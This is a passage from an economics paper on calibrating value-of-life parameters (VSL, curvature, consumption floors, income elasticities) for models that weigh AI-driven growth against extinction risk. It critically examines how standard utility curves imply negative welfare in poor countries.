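The data give the life-year ratio at a single level of consumption. The formula then supplies the ratio at every other level, and the answers differ a great deal:

| Consumption compared with today | v if γ = 1 | v if γ = 2 | v if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| The same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Double | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |
| Ten times | 8.3 | 69 | 649.5 |

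If Americans consumed $400,000 a year, they would value a year of life at about $3.3 million with log utility, $28 million with γ = 2 and $260 million with γ = 3. All three curves exactly match today's value of $250,000 per year of life. A model of transformative AI depends on the bottom rows of this table, for which there are no observations.

Adhami and colleagues wanted VSL estimates from many countries and periods for their comparison of growth across 101 countries, but they found little reliable evidence. They instead assumed log utility, calibrated the curve to the American VSL, and used it to calculate the other values. The ratio comes out just under 2 for both Ethiopia in 2019 and the United States in 1820. They note that their ratios are broadly in line with the World Health Organization's rule of thumb for judging health spending, which values a healthy year at one to three times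 a country's income per head. That gives the curve some support, but the rule is a convention for setting budgets and doesn't measure what Ethiopians would pay for safety.

### What other models have used

The constants can't be compared directly, so the table below shows them with consumption measured in units of the typical person's consumption in each model, along with the life-year ratio. The constant for Murphy and Topel follows from their assumptions, although they don't write their utility function this way.

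| Model | VSL | γ | Consumption per year | ū | Life-year ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | about $10 million | 1, 2 or 3 | $40,000 | 6, 7 or 6.5 | 6 |
| Adhami and colleagues | $7.4 million | 1 | $38,000, including government services | 4.87 | 4.87 |
| Murphy and Topel | $6.3 million | 1.25 | $120,000, including leisure | 7.11 | 3.1 |

Adhami and colleagues divided the EPA's VSL, in 2006 dollars, by 40 years to get $185,000, which is 4.87 times consumption of $38,000. Their consumption figure includes what the government provides, such as public schooling, so the ratio is lower than it would be with a narrower measure. They also tried VSLs half as large and 1.5 times as large, which would put the ratio at about 2.4 and 7.3.

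Murphy and Topel's constant is almost the same as Jones's 7, but their ratio is about half of his. Part of the difference comes from the curvature, since with γ = 1.25, 4 units of the constant only cancel the consumption term. The rest comes from what they count as consumption. Their example is a 50-year-old man who earns $30 an hour and divides 4,000 hours a year equally between work and leisure. He earns $60,000, and they value his leisure at the same wage, which brings his "full consumption" to $120,000. They put the value of a year of his life at $373,000, or 3.1 times his full consumption.

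Dividing the same $373,000 by the $60,000 he spends on goods and services gives a ratio of 6.2. This is the better figure to compare with Jones's 6, because the AI in Jones's model multiplies goods and services but not leisure. The lower ratio would be appropriate for an AI that increased people's goods and free time by the same proportion.

The close match between 6.2 and 6 is partly luck. Murphy and Topel chose γ and the share of the man's full consumption at which he would be as well off dead, then derived the ratio, whereas Jones started with a ratio and solved for the constant. They set the share at 10% but wrote that they knew of no formal evidence on it. When they varied it from 5% to 20% and γ from about 0.8 to 1.4, the value of a year ranged from $169,000 to $731,000, or 3 to 12 times his spending on goods.

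Hall and Jones's $3 million was near the bottom of the VSL estimates they cited, which ranged from about $2 million to $9 million. The model's results seem to have influenced this choice. With a VSL of $5 million, their model implied that the United States should have spent 28% of its income on health in 2000, almost double what it did. This could mean that Americans were spending far too little on health, or that $5 million was too high for this model. Jones's later figure of $10 million is more than three times the earlier $3 million, and inflation explains only part of the increase.

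The VSL alone doesn't determine the value of a year of life either. Murphy and Topel got $373,000 a year from a VSL of $6.3 million, while Jones got only $250,000 from $10 million. Jones divided the VSL by 40 years and valued every year equally. Murphy and Topel discounted later years at the interest rate and let the value of a year vary with age, peaking at around 50.

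## From a lifetime value to a yearly value: age, remaining years and discounting

Jones divides $10 million by 40, which gives the last year of life the same weight as the first. The life-year ratio would change if distant years had less weight, or if the number of years or the figure for consumption were different.

Jones's papers use different figures for consumption per person. In 2023, Jones put it at "around $40,000", which gives the yearly ratio of 6. In 2025, Jones kept the VSL at $10 million but used $56,000, the American average for 2023. An average American's remaining life is then worth about 180 years of consumption, and dividing 180 by 40 gives a yearly ratio of about 4.5.

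This is easy to miss because the later paper never calculates a yearly ratio. Its formula for safety spending uses the value of all remaining life, so the 180 doesn't have to be converted to a yearly value. The difference matters to anyone who uses the newer figures to set ū in a model like the earlier one.

A ratio of about 6 is still reasonable for the United States if the VSL and the consumption figure are both recent. Official VSLs have risen along with consumption, so the newer consumption figure doesn't make 4.5 the better ratio. The Department of Transportation's $14.2 million for 2025, divided by 40 years and by $56,000, gives 6.3. Using consumption from 2025 would lower that slightly.

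### Discounting the later years

If a 40-year-old discounts her distant years, they contribute less to her $10 million, so her near ones must contribute more.

Suppose each year is worth Y dollars to her when it arrives, she has L years left, and she discounts at a rate of r per year. Her VSL is the sum of the discounted years:

VSL = Y/(1+r) + Y/(1+r)² + … + Y/(1+r)^L = Y × [1 − (1+r)^(−L)] / r.

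Solving for Y gives the value of a single year:

Y = r × VSL / [1 − (1+r)^(−L)].

Aldy and Viscusi used this formula in *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects*, with r at 3%. For Jones's 40-year-old, the numerator is $300,000 and the denominator is 1 − 0.307, or 0.693, so a year is worth about $433,000. Discounted at 3%, 40 years count as much as 23 undiscounted years.

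Here is what Jones's $10 million and 40 years give at several discount rates:

| Discount rate | Value of a year | Life-year ratio if consumption is $40,000 | Life-year ratio if consumption is $56,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | 6.25 | 4.5 |
| 1% | $305,000 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| 3% | $433,000 | 10.8 | 7.7 |
| 7% | $750,000 | 18.8 | 13.4 |

With a curvature of 2, unlimited consumption would raise flow utility by 22% if the ratio is 4.5 but by 9% if it is 10.8. A modeller could therefore more than double the apparent benefit of AI without changing the VSL.

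Wage data don't settle the discount rate. Some economists have tried to estimate it from the same job choices that reveal the VSL, by testing whether workers with more years to lose demand more pay for dangerous work. In one such study, Michael Moore and Viscusi found that workers discount their future years at about 10%. At that rate, Jones's $10 million would make a year worth just over $1 million, or about 26 times consumption of $40,000. In a later review, *Age Differences in the Value of Statistical Life*, Aldy and Viscusi called many of the yearly values from this literature surprisingly high and attributed them to the high estimated discount rates.

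### The full life-cycle expression

A constant Y is a simplification, since people's incomes and health change as they age and they may die in any year. The general formula starts from VSL = V/u′(c), where V is again the utility of the rest of a person's life.

Write S_t for her chance of being alive t years from now, c_t for her consumption then and ρ for the rate at which she discounts utility. V is the sum over all future years of

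S_t × u(c_t) / (1+ρ)^t.

To turn this into dollars, we divide by u′(c₀), the utility of one more dollar today. She can also save that dollar. Assume she puts her savings into annuities, contracts that pay an income for as long as she lives, and that they are fairly priced. The money of those who die goes to those who survive, so a dollar saved for t years pays her (1+r)^t/S_t if she is alive, where r is now the interest rate. Her chance of collecting it is S_t, and the two survival terms cancel. If she has planned well, she can't gain by moving another dollar between years, so

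u′(c₀) = u′(c_t) × (1+r)^t / (1+ρ)^t.

Dividing each year's term in V by this expression removes ρ and gives

VSL = the sum over t of S_t × [u(c_t)/u′(c_t)] / (1+r)^t.

The VSL is thus a discounted sum of yearly values, each weighted by the chance of living to that year. Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif (2018), in *Mortality Risk, Insurance, and the Value of Life*, derive the same result in continuous time and add each year's income minus consumption to its value, as Murphy and Topel did. Jones's conversion is the special case in which r is zero and every year has the same value. The survival chances then add up to her remaining life expectancy, 40 years, so the VSL is 40 times the value of one year.

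Expected growth in consumption lowers today's ratio. Suppose a woman has log utility, doesn't discount and expects her consumption to grow by 2% a year for 40 years. Halfway through, the log of her consumption will be 0.4 higher than it is now, so her average year has 0.4 more units of flow utility than this one. If the average is 6.25, this year's flow utility is 5.85.

Growth makes a bigger difference when we discount, because the 3% in the table is a rate for dollars and a model's ρ is a rate for utility. The two are equal only if consumption stays flat. With log utility and 2% growth, an interest rate of 3% corresponds to a ρ of about 1%, because even patient people need a reward for saving if they expect to be richer. The full sum with these numbers gives a ratio today of about 7.2. The 10.8 in the table uses the same interest rate but assumes that a year of life will be worth no more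 dollars in 2060 than it is now.

A modeller should therefore discount utility in the calibration at the same rate her model uses for people's own future years. Jones's 2025 model discounts at 1% a year, which corresponds to the second row of the table, or a little below it if consumption grows.

Declining health has the opposite effect. Suppose flow utility falls steadily over the 40 years, until the last year is worth half as much as the first. The average year is then worth three quarters of the first, so an average ratio of 6.25 implies a ratio of 8.3 today. Growth and declining health partly offset each other, so the assumption of equal years is less crude than it looks. The value of an average year is also more relevant to a model of extinction than the value of the year in which a woman turns 40.

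### How the VSL changes with age

The VSL follows an inverted U over a person's life. Most 20-year-olds can't borrow freely against future earnings to spread their consumption evenly over their lives. They have little to spend, so they miss each dollar more and pay less for safety. The VSL rises with their incomes until the loss of remaining years outweighs the gain in income. Some theoretical models predict instead that the VSL is highest at birth and falls for the rest of life, as it would if every year were worth the same, but they assume that people can borrow and spread their consumption in this way.

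Early wage studies found that the VSL fell with age, but the decline was implausibly steep. In several studies, the VSL turned negative somewhere between the ages of 42 and 60. This was partly because the studies assigned every worker in an industry the same risk of death. Aldy and Viscusi report that a 60-year-old in manufacturing is 80% more likely to die on the job than a 30-year-old. Older workers have fewer accidents, but their accidents are more often fatal.

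Aldy and Viscusi calculated death rates separately for each industry and age group and matched them to the wages of American workers from 1993 to 2000. They ran 360 regressions, one for each age from 18 to 62 in each of the eight years, then fitted a curve through the resulting VSLs. They fitted a second curve that adjusted for year of birth. A 60-year-old in 1995 belonged to a poorer generation than a 30-year-old did, so comparing their VSLs directly mixes the effect of ageing with the effect of being born earlier.

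| VSL in 2000 dollars | Age 18 | Peak | Age 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers of different ages at the same time | $4.9 million | $8.3 million at 39 | $1.7 million |
| Adjusted for year of birth | $3.4 million | $7.8 million at 46 | $5.1 million |

Both curves rise and then fall with age, but the fall is much gentler after the adjustment for year of birth. The value of a single year of life also rises and then falls. With that adjustment and a 3% discount rate, it averages $302,000, peaks at $401,000 at age 54 and is still about $350,000 at 62. Murphy and Topel's model produces a similar shape because they assumed that consumption and health both decline late in life.

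Other evidence on older workers is less clear. One team used the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans, and found a VSL of $14 million for workers aged 61 to 65. But the same regressions gave large negative VSLs for workers under 50, which is a good reason to distrust the results. Kniesner, Viscusi and a co-author accounted for consumption at each age and found that the VSL peaks in the early fifties and then stays only slightly below the peak.

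Jones's choice of a 40-year-old fits this evidence well. Workers in the wage studies that regulators use are 35 to 40 years old on average, so a VSL from those studies belongs with about 40 remaining years. A person's VSL is also near its lifetime peak at that age. Dividing an 18-year-old's much lower VSL by her 60 or so remaining years would give a far lower yearly value, even if her years were just as good. She is short of money, so her u′(c) is high, which is enough on its own to lower her VSL.

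### When a shorter life has a higher VSL

The same mechanism can raise the VSL of someone whose prospects have just got worse. In a calculation by Bauer and colleagues, a 70-year-old develops chronic conditions that make everyday life difficult and cut her life expectancy by nearly seven years. Her VSL rises from $2.9 million to $4.3 million.

She has lost utility, so V is lower. But she had been saving for an old age she now probably won't reach. Her savings aren't in an annuity and would be no use to her if she died early, so she starts to spend them. As her consumption rises, each further dollar matters less to her, and u′(c) falls by more than V does, which raises her VSL. If all her wealth had been in annuities, she would have had no reason to speed up her spending, and her VSL would have fallen.

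The typical effect is much smaller than in this example. In a later version of the work, *Health Risk and the Value of Life*, Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif (2023) simulated about 22,000 Americans who were healthy at 50 and developed illnesses at realistic rates up to age 80. On average, a new illness raised the VSL by $130,000, or 3.3%. They also divided the VSL by remaining "quality-adjusted" years, which count for less when health is poor. At 70, the sickest people would pay 2.4 times as much per quality-adjusted year as the healthiest. In the published article, Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif (2025) put this ratio at nearly two to one between sick and healthy adults.

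These are simulations, and they rely on assumptions about utility that no one has tested on dying patients. The utility function is standard, however, and much like Jones's: CRRA with a constant. The authors also prove that with this function and positive flow utility, a drop in life expectancy raises the VSL if the person has no annuities, their quality of life is unchanged, and their discount rate is at least as high as the interest rate.

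This is a problem for anyone who calibrates ū by dividing VSL by remaining years. Suppose the 70-year-old's illness cut her remaining years from 14 to 7. Division would give about $207,000 a year before the illness and $614,000 after it, even though the illness did not make each year three times as good. Division works for a person whose consumption is steady, so a healthy worker in mid-career is a much better candidate than a patient spending down her savings.

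It also means that an old person's VSL depends partly on how her country pays for retirement. A public pension is a kind of annuity that supports her spending at 85. This lowers u′(c) at that age and raises her VSL, even if she enjoys being 85 no more than she would without the pension.

### The "senior death discount"

Governments have had to decide whether to use these age patterns in policy. According to Aldy and Viscusi, Canada used a VSL for people over 65 in 2000 that was 25% below the VSL for younger people, and the European Commission recommended a VSL that declines with age in 2001. In 2002, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried two alternatives alongside its usual method when it analyzed Clear Skies, a plan to cut air pollution. One counted the life-years saved. The other gave people over 70 a VSL equal to 63% of everyone else's, which would reduce the agency's standard $6.3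 million VSL to about $4 million.

The choice made a large difference to the estimated benefits because most of the deaths the plan would prevent were among people over 65. It also met strong political opposition. Opponents called it the "senior death discount", and in May 2003 the agency dropped all adjustments for age.

The case for giving older people a lower VSL is that a safety rule only postpones death. At the time, a 40-year-old American could expect to live 40 more years and a 60-year-old 23, so the same cut in risk gains the younger person more life. If each year has the same value and we discount future years at 3%, the 60-year-old's VSL is 71% of the 40-year-old's. By the same calculation, the agency's figure of 63% corresponds to about 19 remaining years. Most people over seventy have fewer, so the figure was higher than the agency's own method implied for them.

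Opponents of the senior discount could answer that the government shouldn't protect citizens less because they are old, just as it doesn't use a lower VSL for the poor, who would also pay less for safety. They could also point out that Aldy and Viscusi's data stop at 62, well below the ages the discount applied to. Adjusted for year of birth, the VSL at 62 is 35% below its peak but still higher than at 18, so if this evidence justifies a discount for seniors, it also justifies one for teenagers.

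Aldy and Viscusi conclude from their data that the VSL varies with age. That seems to describe correctly what workers will pay for safety. Whether a regulator should use different values for different ages is a question of fairness, because a policy may protect some age groups more than others. Extinction would kill people of every age, so this concern seems not to apply to it.

### Whose age belongs in an extinction model

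To set ū, we need a VSL and a number of remaining years that belong to the same person. The model covers everyone's death but is built around a 40-year-old, because people of about that age trade wages against danger in every dataset. Dividing a worker's $10 million by a newborn's 80 years would give $125,000 a year and a ratio of about 3, but it would combine figures from two different people.

Once we have ū, we can apply it to people of any age. Jones's 2023 model doesn't distinguish between ages. Everyone has the same flow utility forever, so the ratio for an average person is enough. A model that adds up what each living person would lose must include their remaining years. At $250,000 a year without discounting, a newborn would lose $20 million and a 60-year-old $5.75 million. With a 3% discount rate and $433,000 a year, the losses are $13.1 million and $7.1 million. The average American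 is close to 40, so a 40-year-old's loss is a fair approximation of the average loss in the United States. The world's population is younger and would lose more years per person.

The alternative is to average the VSLs that economists observe at each age. The total would be lower, because young and old workers have lower VSLs than those in mid-career. But this method would count a student's death as a smaller loss partly because she can't yet borrow against her future salary, which is a poor reason to value her life less. It is better to estimate ū from people in mid-career and apply it to everyone's remaining years.

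A newborn's whole life is the right unit only if the model also counts people who haven't been born. The model then needs a value for childhood, on which the wage data contain no evidence.

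## The consumption level below which the model ranks death above life

The calibration is based on people who consume about $40,000 a year, but most of the world lives on much less. Bea's flow utility is zero when she consumes about $5,700 a year, a level we can call the consumption floor. Below it, her flow utility is negative and the model ranks death above life.

### Where the floor lies

Measure consumption so that the person used in the calibration consumes 1, and write v for her life-year ratio. Her constant ū is then v + 1/(γ−1). Setting flow utility to zero gives

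c^(1−γ) = (γ−1)ū = 1 + (γ−1)v,

and therefore

floor = [1 + (γ−1)v]^(−1/(γ−1)).

With log utility, the condition is v + log c = 0, so the floor is e^(−v). Both results are shares of the calibrated person's consumption, which the table converts to dollars for someone who consumes $40,000. The ratios of 1.5 and 8.75 correspond to the ends of Banzhaf's range for the American VSL.

| Curvature | Floor if the ratio is 6 | Floor if it is 1.5 | Floor if it is 8.75 |
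|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | $100 | $8,900 | $6 |
| γ = 2 | $5,700 | $16,000 | $4,100 |
| γ = 3 | $11,100 | $20,000 | $9,300 |

A higher value of life lowers the floor because it raises the whole utility curve. With log utility and a ratio of 6, the floor is 27 cents a day, which is too little to live on, so it causes no problem. With γ = 2, no VSL in Banzhaf's range brings the floor below $4,000.

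These floors are high by historical standards. Jones puts US growth at about 2% a year over the past 150 years. If consumption grew at that rate to reach $40,000 in 2023, the average American passed the γ = 2 floor of $5,700 around 1926 and the γ = 3 floor of $11,100 around 1959. A model with γ = 3 therefore ranks the average American life before about 1959 below death. Jones also notes that living standards in the least developed countries are about a fiftieth of the American level, and that most people in history lived on not much less. With γ = 2, a fiftieth of American consumption gives a flow utility of 7 − 50 = −43.

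### How many people live below the floor

Jones and Klenow (2010) compared living standards across countries in *Beyond GDP?*, using household surveys from 13 of them. We used their figures for average consumption and the spread of consumption within each country to roughly estimate the shares of people below each floor, shown in the table. Our estimates assume a life-year ratio of 6 for the average American and a lognormal distribution of consumption, which means that the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve.

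| Country | Average consumption (US = 100) | Below the floor if γ = 2 | Below the floor if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | under 0.1% | 2% |
| Mexico | 28 | 23% | 62% |
| Brazil | 17 | 56% | 86% |
| South Africa | 16 | 62% | 86% |
| China | 7 | 94% | over 99% |
| Indonesia | 7 | 97% | over 99% |
| India | 5 | over 99% | over 99% |
| Malawi | 1.3 | over 99% | over 99% |

With log utility, hardly anyone is below the floor, even in Malawi.

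The surveys are old, dating from 1993 for South Africa to 2006 for Mexico and Indonesia. China and India have grown much richer since, so the shares of their people below the floor would be lower now. But the average Indian's consumption, relative to an American's, would have had to be almost three times as high to reach the floor for γ = 2.

Price differences between countries don't explain the result either, because the consumption figures already account for a dollar buying more in India than in the United States. At market exchange rates, the poor countries would look even poorer. The adjustment is imperfect, and Jones and Klenow's *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”* (2016) warns that the quality of goods and services is hard to compare between countries, especially in education and health. Prices may also be lower in the poorer parts of a country, in which case the surveys overstate inequality.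 But an error would have to be enormous to lift most Indians or Malawians above the floor.

A planner who used the γ = 2 curve for the whole world would get absurd results. The average Malawian in the survey has a flow utility of about −68, and the average American has 6. One Malawian life therefore offsets the value of about eleven American lives, and the planner could count extinction as a gain because it would kill poor people whose utility is negative.

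### Rosen's second threshold

The curve also causes problems well above the floor. In a village of ten people who each consume $8,000 a year and have Bea's utility function, everyone has a flow utility of 2 and so ranks life above death. If they draw lots so that three die and the other seven share everything, each survivor consumes about $11,400 and has a flow utility of 3.5. Before the draw, a villager's expected flow utility is 0.7 × 3.5 = 2.45, which is more than the 2 she has now, so the model favours the lottery.

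In general, a person who survives with probability p and then consumes c/p has an expected flow utility of p · u(c/p). Starting from certain survival, a small cut in p costs her u(c) per unit of probability and gains her u′(c)c in extra consumption. The lottery is attractive if u(c) is less than u′(c)c, which is the same as a life-year ratio below 1. This is the point at which people in Rosen's basic model stop paying for a longer life. It lies at

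[γ / (1 + (γ−1)v)]^(1/(γ−1)),

or e^(1−v) with log utility. For a ratio of 6 at $40,000, that comes to about $270 a year when γ = 1, $11,400 when γ = 2 and $19,200 when γ = 3.

Hall and Jones describe mortality below this threshold as a good rather than a bad. They add that if a person can change her own mortality rate, her expected utility at a fixed rate is a poor guide to her welfare. This doesn't affect their results because their planner already chooses the best mortality rate. Jones cites Rosen for the idea that the ratio perhaps can't fall below 1, since anyone would give up a year's consumption to have a year's consumption.

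Like the village lottery, AI offers higher consumption in return for a chance of death. Jones expects people in poor countries, and poor people in the United States, to be more willing to accept this trade, because an extra dollar does more for them. That is reasonable up to a point. In the earlier example where AI makes consumption unlimited overnight, a world of people like Bea would accept at most a 14% chance of extinction. If they consumed $8,000 each, the limit would be 71%, and at $5,700 it would be 100%. Below the floor, the model predicts that they would choose certain extinction over staying as they are.

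### How Jones and Klenow dealt with poor countries

Jones and Klenow needed one utility function that worked for both Malawi and the United States. They imagined a person, named Rawls after the philosopher, who will spend his whole life in one country but doesn't know whether he'll be rich or poor there or how long he'll live. They asked what share of American consumption would make him indifferent between living in the United States and living in another country.

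Jones and Klenow's main version uses log utility with a constant of 5, calibrated to a VSL of $6 million. Without the leisure term, flow utility reaches zero at 0.7% of American consumption. The average Malawian consumed about twice that. Expected flow utility is positive at every age in all 13 countries, though they acknowledge in the appendix that some of their parameter values made flow utility negative for some people in the poorest ones. They say this may understate welfare there, but add that a life can be worth living overall even if utility is negative in some years.

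Even a slightly positive flow utility gives odd results. Life expectancy was lower in Malawi (about 50) than in South Africa (61), yet short lives cut measured welfare by less in Malawi (about a third) than in South Africa (more than 40%), because the years that Malawians lose count for so little in the model. By this measure, Americans were 106 times as well off as Malawians. The figure rose to 796 when Jones and Klenow valued the lost years at American flow utility.

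Malawi is also below Rosen's threshold, even with log utility. Jones and Klenow estimate that the rest of a 40-year-old's life is worth 170 years of her consumption in the United States and 12.6 years in Malawi. If a 40-year-old Malawian has more than about 13 years left, each remaining year is worth less to her, on average, than a year of her current consumption.

With a more curved utility function, Rawls would have preferred death to life in countries like Malawi. Jones and Klenow prevented this by adding a fixed amount to everyone's consumption before applying the function. They added 5% of average American consumption for γ = 1.5 and 20% for γ = 2, round numbers large enough to make expected lifetime utility positive in every country. If average American consumption is $40,000, the larger addition is $8,000 a year, about fifteen times what the average Malawian consumed.

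### Is the calibration wrong, or the curve?

One reading is that the floor discredits the calibration outside rich countries. Poor people work hard to keep themselves and their children alive, and in surveys they generally rate their lives as worth living. Jones and Klenow cite work by Michael Kremer and colleagues, who used the value that people in rural Kenya put on clean water to estimate what preventing a child's death was worth to them. The estimate, between $769 and $3,006, is tiny by American standards but positive, whereas the γ = 2 curve would make it negative.

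The calibration takes American workers' behaviour as evidence of how good their lives are, so it would be arbitrary to dismiss the same kind of evidence from a mother in Kenya. A defender of the floor could object that people cling to life out of instinct or for their children's sake, so their behaviour doesn't prove that their lives are good, but that objection would apply to the American workers too.

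The other reading is that the American ratio of 6 is right and the problem is the formula. When γ is 1 or more, utility, given by c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) or by log c when γ = 1, falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so the model must have a floor below which it ranks death above life. The choice of γ and the VSL determines that floor, so the modeller can't separately set it at a sensible level.

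The conflict is clearer if we start with the floor, as Growiec and Prettner do by anchoring utility at subsistence. If we keep γ = 2 but set the floor at $1,000 a year, an American's life-year ratio has to be 39. A year of her life would then be worth about $1.6 million and her VSL would be about $62 million, more than four times the top of Banzhaf's range. With γ = 1.25, the curvature Murphy and Topel used, a floor of $1,000 is almost exactly consistent with a ratio of 6.

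The second reading is more convincing because the VSL studies describe people near American consumption and give no evidence for a curve that falls so steeply at a seventh of that level. The AI models start from American consumption and go up, so they never reach the floor, but their results can still depend on how we remove it.

### Four repairs

The simplest way to lower the floor and get sensible results for Malawi is to reduce the curvature, γ. With a ratio of 6, the floor falls from $5,700 when γ is 2 to $2,500 when γ is 1.5, and to about $1,000 when γ is 1.25. But this sets aside the evidence that led Hall and Jones to a curvature of about 2. It also makes Americans in the model far more willing to gamble on AI, because they have more to gain. With γ = 1.25, the constant is 10, so unlimited consumption would raise flow utility from 6 to 10, and the highest extinction risk they would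 accept in the overnight example would rise from 14% to 40%.

Giving each country its own constant would avoid negative utility in poor countries without changing the American calibration, but it would imply that people from poor countries get far more out of the same life. Suppose a woman consumes $4,000 a year and values a year of life at twice that. With γ = 2, her constant has to be 30, which makes her flow utility 20, more than three times an American's. If she moved to Ohio and consumed $40,000, her flow utility would be 29, while her neighbour's would be 6. Jones and Klenow use one set of preferences for every country for much the same reason that economists use one set of prices to compare GDPs. Separate constants would also require reliable local VSLs, which are scarce in poor countries.

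**A subsistence term.** Jones and Klenow's addition to consumption works better than its arbitrary size would suggest. Add 0.2 to consumption, keep γ = 2, and recalibrate to a ratio of 6 at American consumption. The utility function becomes

u(c) = 5 − 1/(c + 0.2),

which is zero when c is zero. The life-year ratio simplifies to 1 + 5c, so it never falls below 1 at any positive consumption. The floor and Rosen's threshold both disappear. Unlimited consumption would raise an American's flow utility from 4.17 to 5, so the limit in the overnight example is 17%, close to the original 14%. The absurd results for poor countries are therefore not, on their own, a reason to abandon the cautious results for rich ones.

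The drawback is that the model credits each person with $8,000 of income they don't receive. Part of it could perhaps represent things that consumption data miss, such as family and friends, but Jones and Klenow don't make this argument. The added income also makes very poor people almost indifferent to risk. The average Malawian's effective curvature falls from 2 to about 0.13, which implies that she would hardly mind staking half her food on a fair coin toss. That is hard to believe of someone close to hunger. Her flow utility, though positive, is only 8% of an American's.

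The economists Juan Carlos Córdoba and Marla Ripoll have proposed preferences in which a person's attitude to the risk of death doesn't depend on how fast extra spending loses value to her. A simple version describes each life by the steady level of consumption that would be equally good, then reduces that amount for the risk of death. For example, a life equivalent to consumption of c, with survival probability p, could be valued at p⁶ · c. Offsetting a 1% risk of death then takes about 6% more consumption, as the American ratio implies. The value is positive at any positive level of consumption, and γ can be high enough to fit the evidence on saving.

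This version sets no ceiling on acceptable risk, however, because enough consumption would justify any chance of extinction short of certainty. Tenfold consumption would justify a 32% chance, compared with 13% for Bea. In a single gamble between life and death, p⁶ · c ranks the options exactly as the old formula does with no constant and γ = 5/6. A Malawian and an American would therefore give up the same share of their consumption for the same small cut in risk. The subsistence term, by contrast, implies a ratio of 6 for the American and barely more than 1 for the Malawian.

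## How fast the value of life rises with income: two tests of the calibration

The last two repairs imply that rich and poor people pay different amounts for safety. Economists can test these predictions by comparing what richer and poorer people actually pay. They can also look at health spending, since medical care is one of the main ways a whole country gives up consumption for longer lives.

### The elasticity that the formula predicts

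The dollar value of a year of life is u(c)/u′(c). Suppose consumption rises by 1%. Flow utility, the top of the fraction, rises by u′(c)c/u(c) percent, which is 1/v. The utility of one more dollar, the bottom of the fraction, falls by γ percent. The value of the year therefore rises by the sum of the two:

income elasticity = γ + 1/v.

With a life-year ratio of 6, the elasticity is about 1.2 when γ is 1, 2.2 when γ is 2 and 3.2 when γ is 3.

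Measured elasticities can therefore provide a lot of information about γ but very little about ū. The constant ū affects the elasticity only through 1/v, and raising v from 3 to 9 changes the elasticity by only 0.22.

The VSL has the same elasticity as the value of a life-year if the richer person is richer by the same proportion in every year of her life. A temporary rise in income raises the VSL by much less. Suppose a woman gets a bonus worth 10% of a year's consumption and spreads it over 40 years. Her consumption rises by 0.25%, and with γ = 2 her VSL rises by about 0.5%. An economist who compared that 0.5% with the 10% bonus would report an elasticity of 0.05 instead of 2.2.

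### What wages and surveys show

Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, collected 953 VSL estimates, four fifths of them American, from 68 wage studies. They regressed the logarithm of each estimate on the logarithm of the workers' average income, so the coefficient is the elasticity. They also gave each study its own intercept to remove the effects of its particular methods, so the result depends on studies that report VSLs for several groups of workers with different incomes. The elasticity was 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and just above 1 elsewhere.

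The American figure is about half of what log utility predicts and little more than a quarter of what γ = 2 predicts, but there are reasons to distrust it. Viscusi and Masterman had to drop 72 negative estimates, because negative numbers have no logarithm, and then tried to correct for the resulting bias. Wage data are also an awkward source, because the wage is both the measure of income and the variable the original studies were designed to explain.

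The foreign estimates average $15.6 million, compared with $13.0 million for the American ones, even though the foreign workers earned about a third less. Viscusi and Masterman attribute this to researchers abroad, who treat American VSLs as the benchmark and tend not to publish results far below them. That would make the effect of income look smaller than it is when we compare countries. But selective publication can also push the elasticity up, and when Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles corrected for it in an earlier set of studies, they got only 0.20 to 0.38.

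Surveys cover more poor countries. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, assembled 1,145 survey estimates from 27 countries. The income elasticity was about 1 in a simple regression and about 0.7 after they accounted for the respondents' age and the size and type of the risk. When they estimated it at different points in the range of VSLs, it was about 1.0 where the VSL was below $2 million and about 0.55 above that.

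That pattern is as hard to reconcile with the standard formula as the low numbers are. In the formula, the elasticity can fall as people get richer only if the life-year ratio rises. The ratio rises only if the value of a year grows faster than consumption, which requires an elasticity above 1. No choice of γ and ū can therefore produce an elasticity that falls from 1.0 to 0.55, so either the measurements or the formula is wrong.

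Studies with other designs have found higher elasticities. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn studied how the value of life in the United States changed between 1940 and 1980 as workers' incomes grew, and found an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7. Kniesner, Viscusi and James Ziliak looked at different parts of the wage distribution in a single sample of workers and found 1.23 to 2.24. Hammitt and Ibarrarán compared countries and found 1.4 to 2.0.

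Subtracting 1/v from each elasticity gives the γ it implies. The table uses a v of 6. A lower v, which would suit poorer countries and earlier decades, would make γ lower.

| Evidence | Income elasticity | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|
| American wage studies (Viscusi and Masterman) | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Surveys where the VSL is high (Masterman and Viscusi) | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| American workers over time (Costa and Kahn) | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
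| Comparison between countries (Hammitt and Ibarrarán) | 1.4 to 2.0 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| American workers at different wages (Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak) | 1.23 to 2.24 | 1.1 to 2.1 |

Nothing here supports a γ of 3.

A model of AI extinction risk needs an estimate of how the value of life changes when a whole society becomes permanently richer, and Costa and Kahn's design comes closest to measuring that. It is only one study, though, and much besides income changed in American workplaces over those forty years. Jones cites it in *Life and Growth* (2013 working paper, published in 2016) among the evidence that the value of life rises roughly twice as fast as income, which he takes to be consistent with a γ of about 2. Costa and Kahn's own range is lower, and subtracting 1/v from it gives a γ of at most 1.5.

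High elasticities also give strangely low VSLs for poor countries. Viscusi and Masterman start from an American VSL of $9.6 million, apply an elasticity of 1, and get $107,000 for the World Bank's low-income group. An elasticity of 2.2 applied to the same income gap gives about $500. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, thought that several kinds of evidence supported elasticities above 1. But they cautioned that such elasticities can produce VSLs smaller than a person's expected future earnings or consumption, and suggested using that amount as a lower bound. If we use consumption and ignore discounting, their bound is equivalent to an average life-year ratio of 1, which is also Rosen's threshold.

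### Kaplow's puzzle

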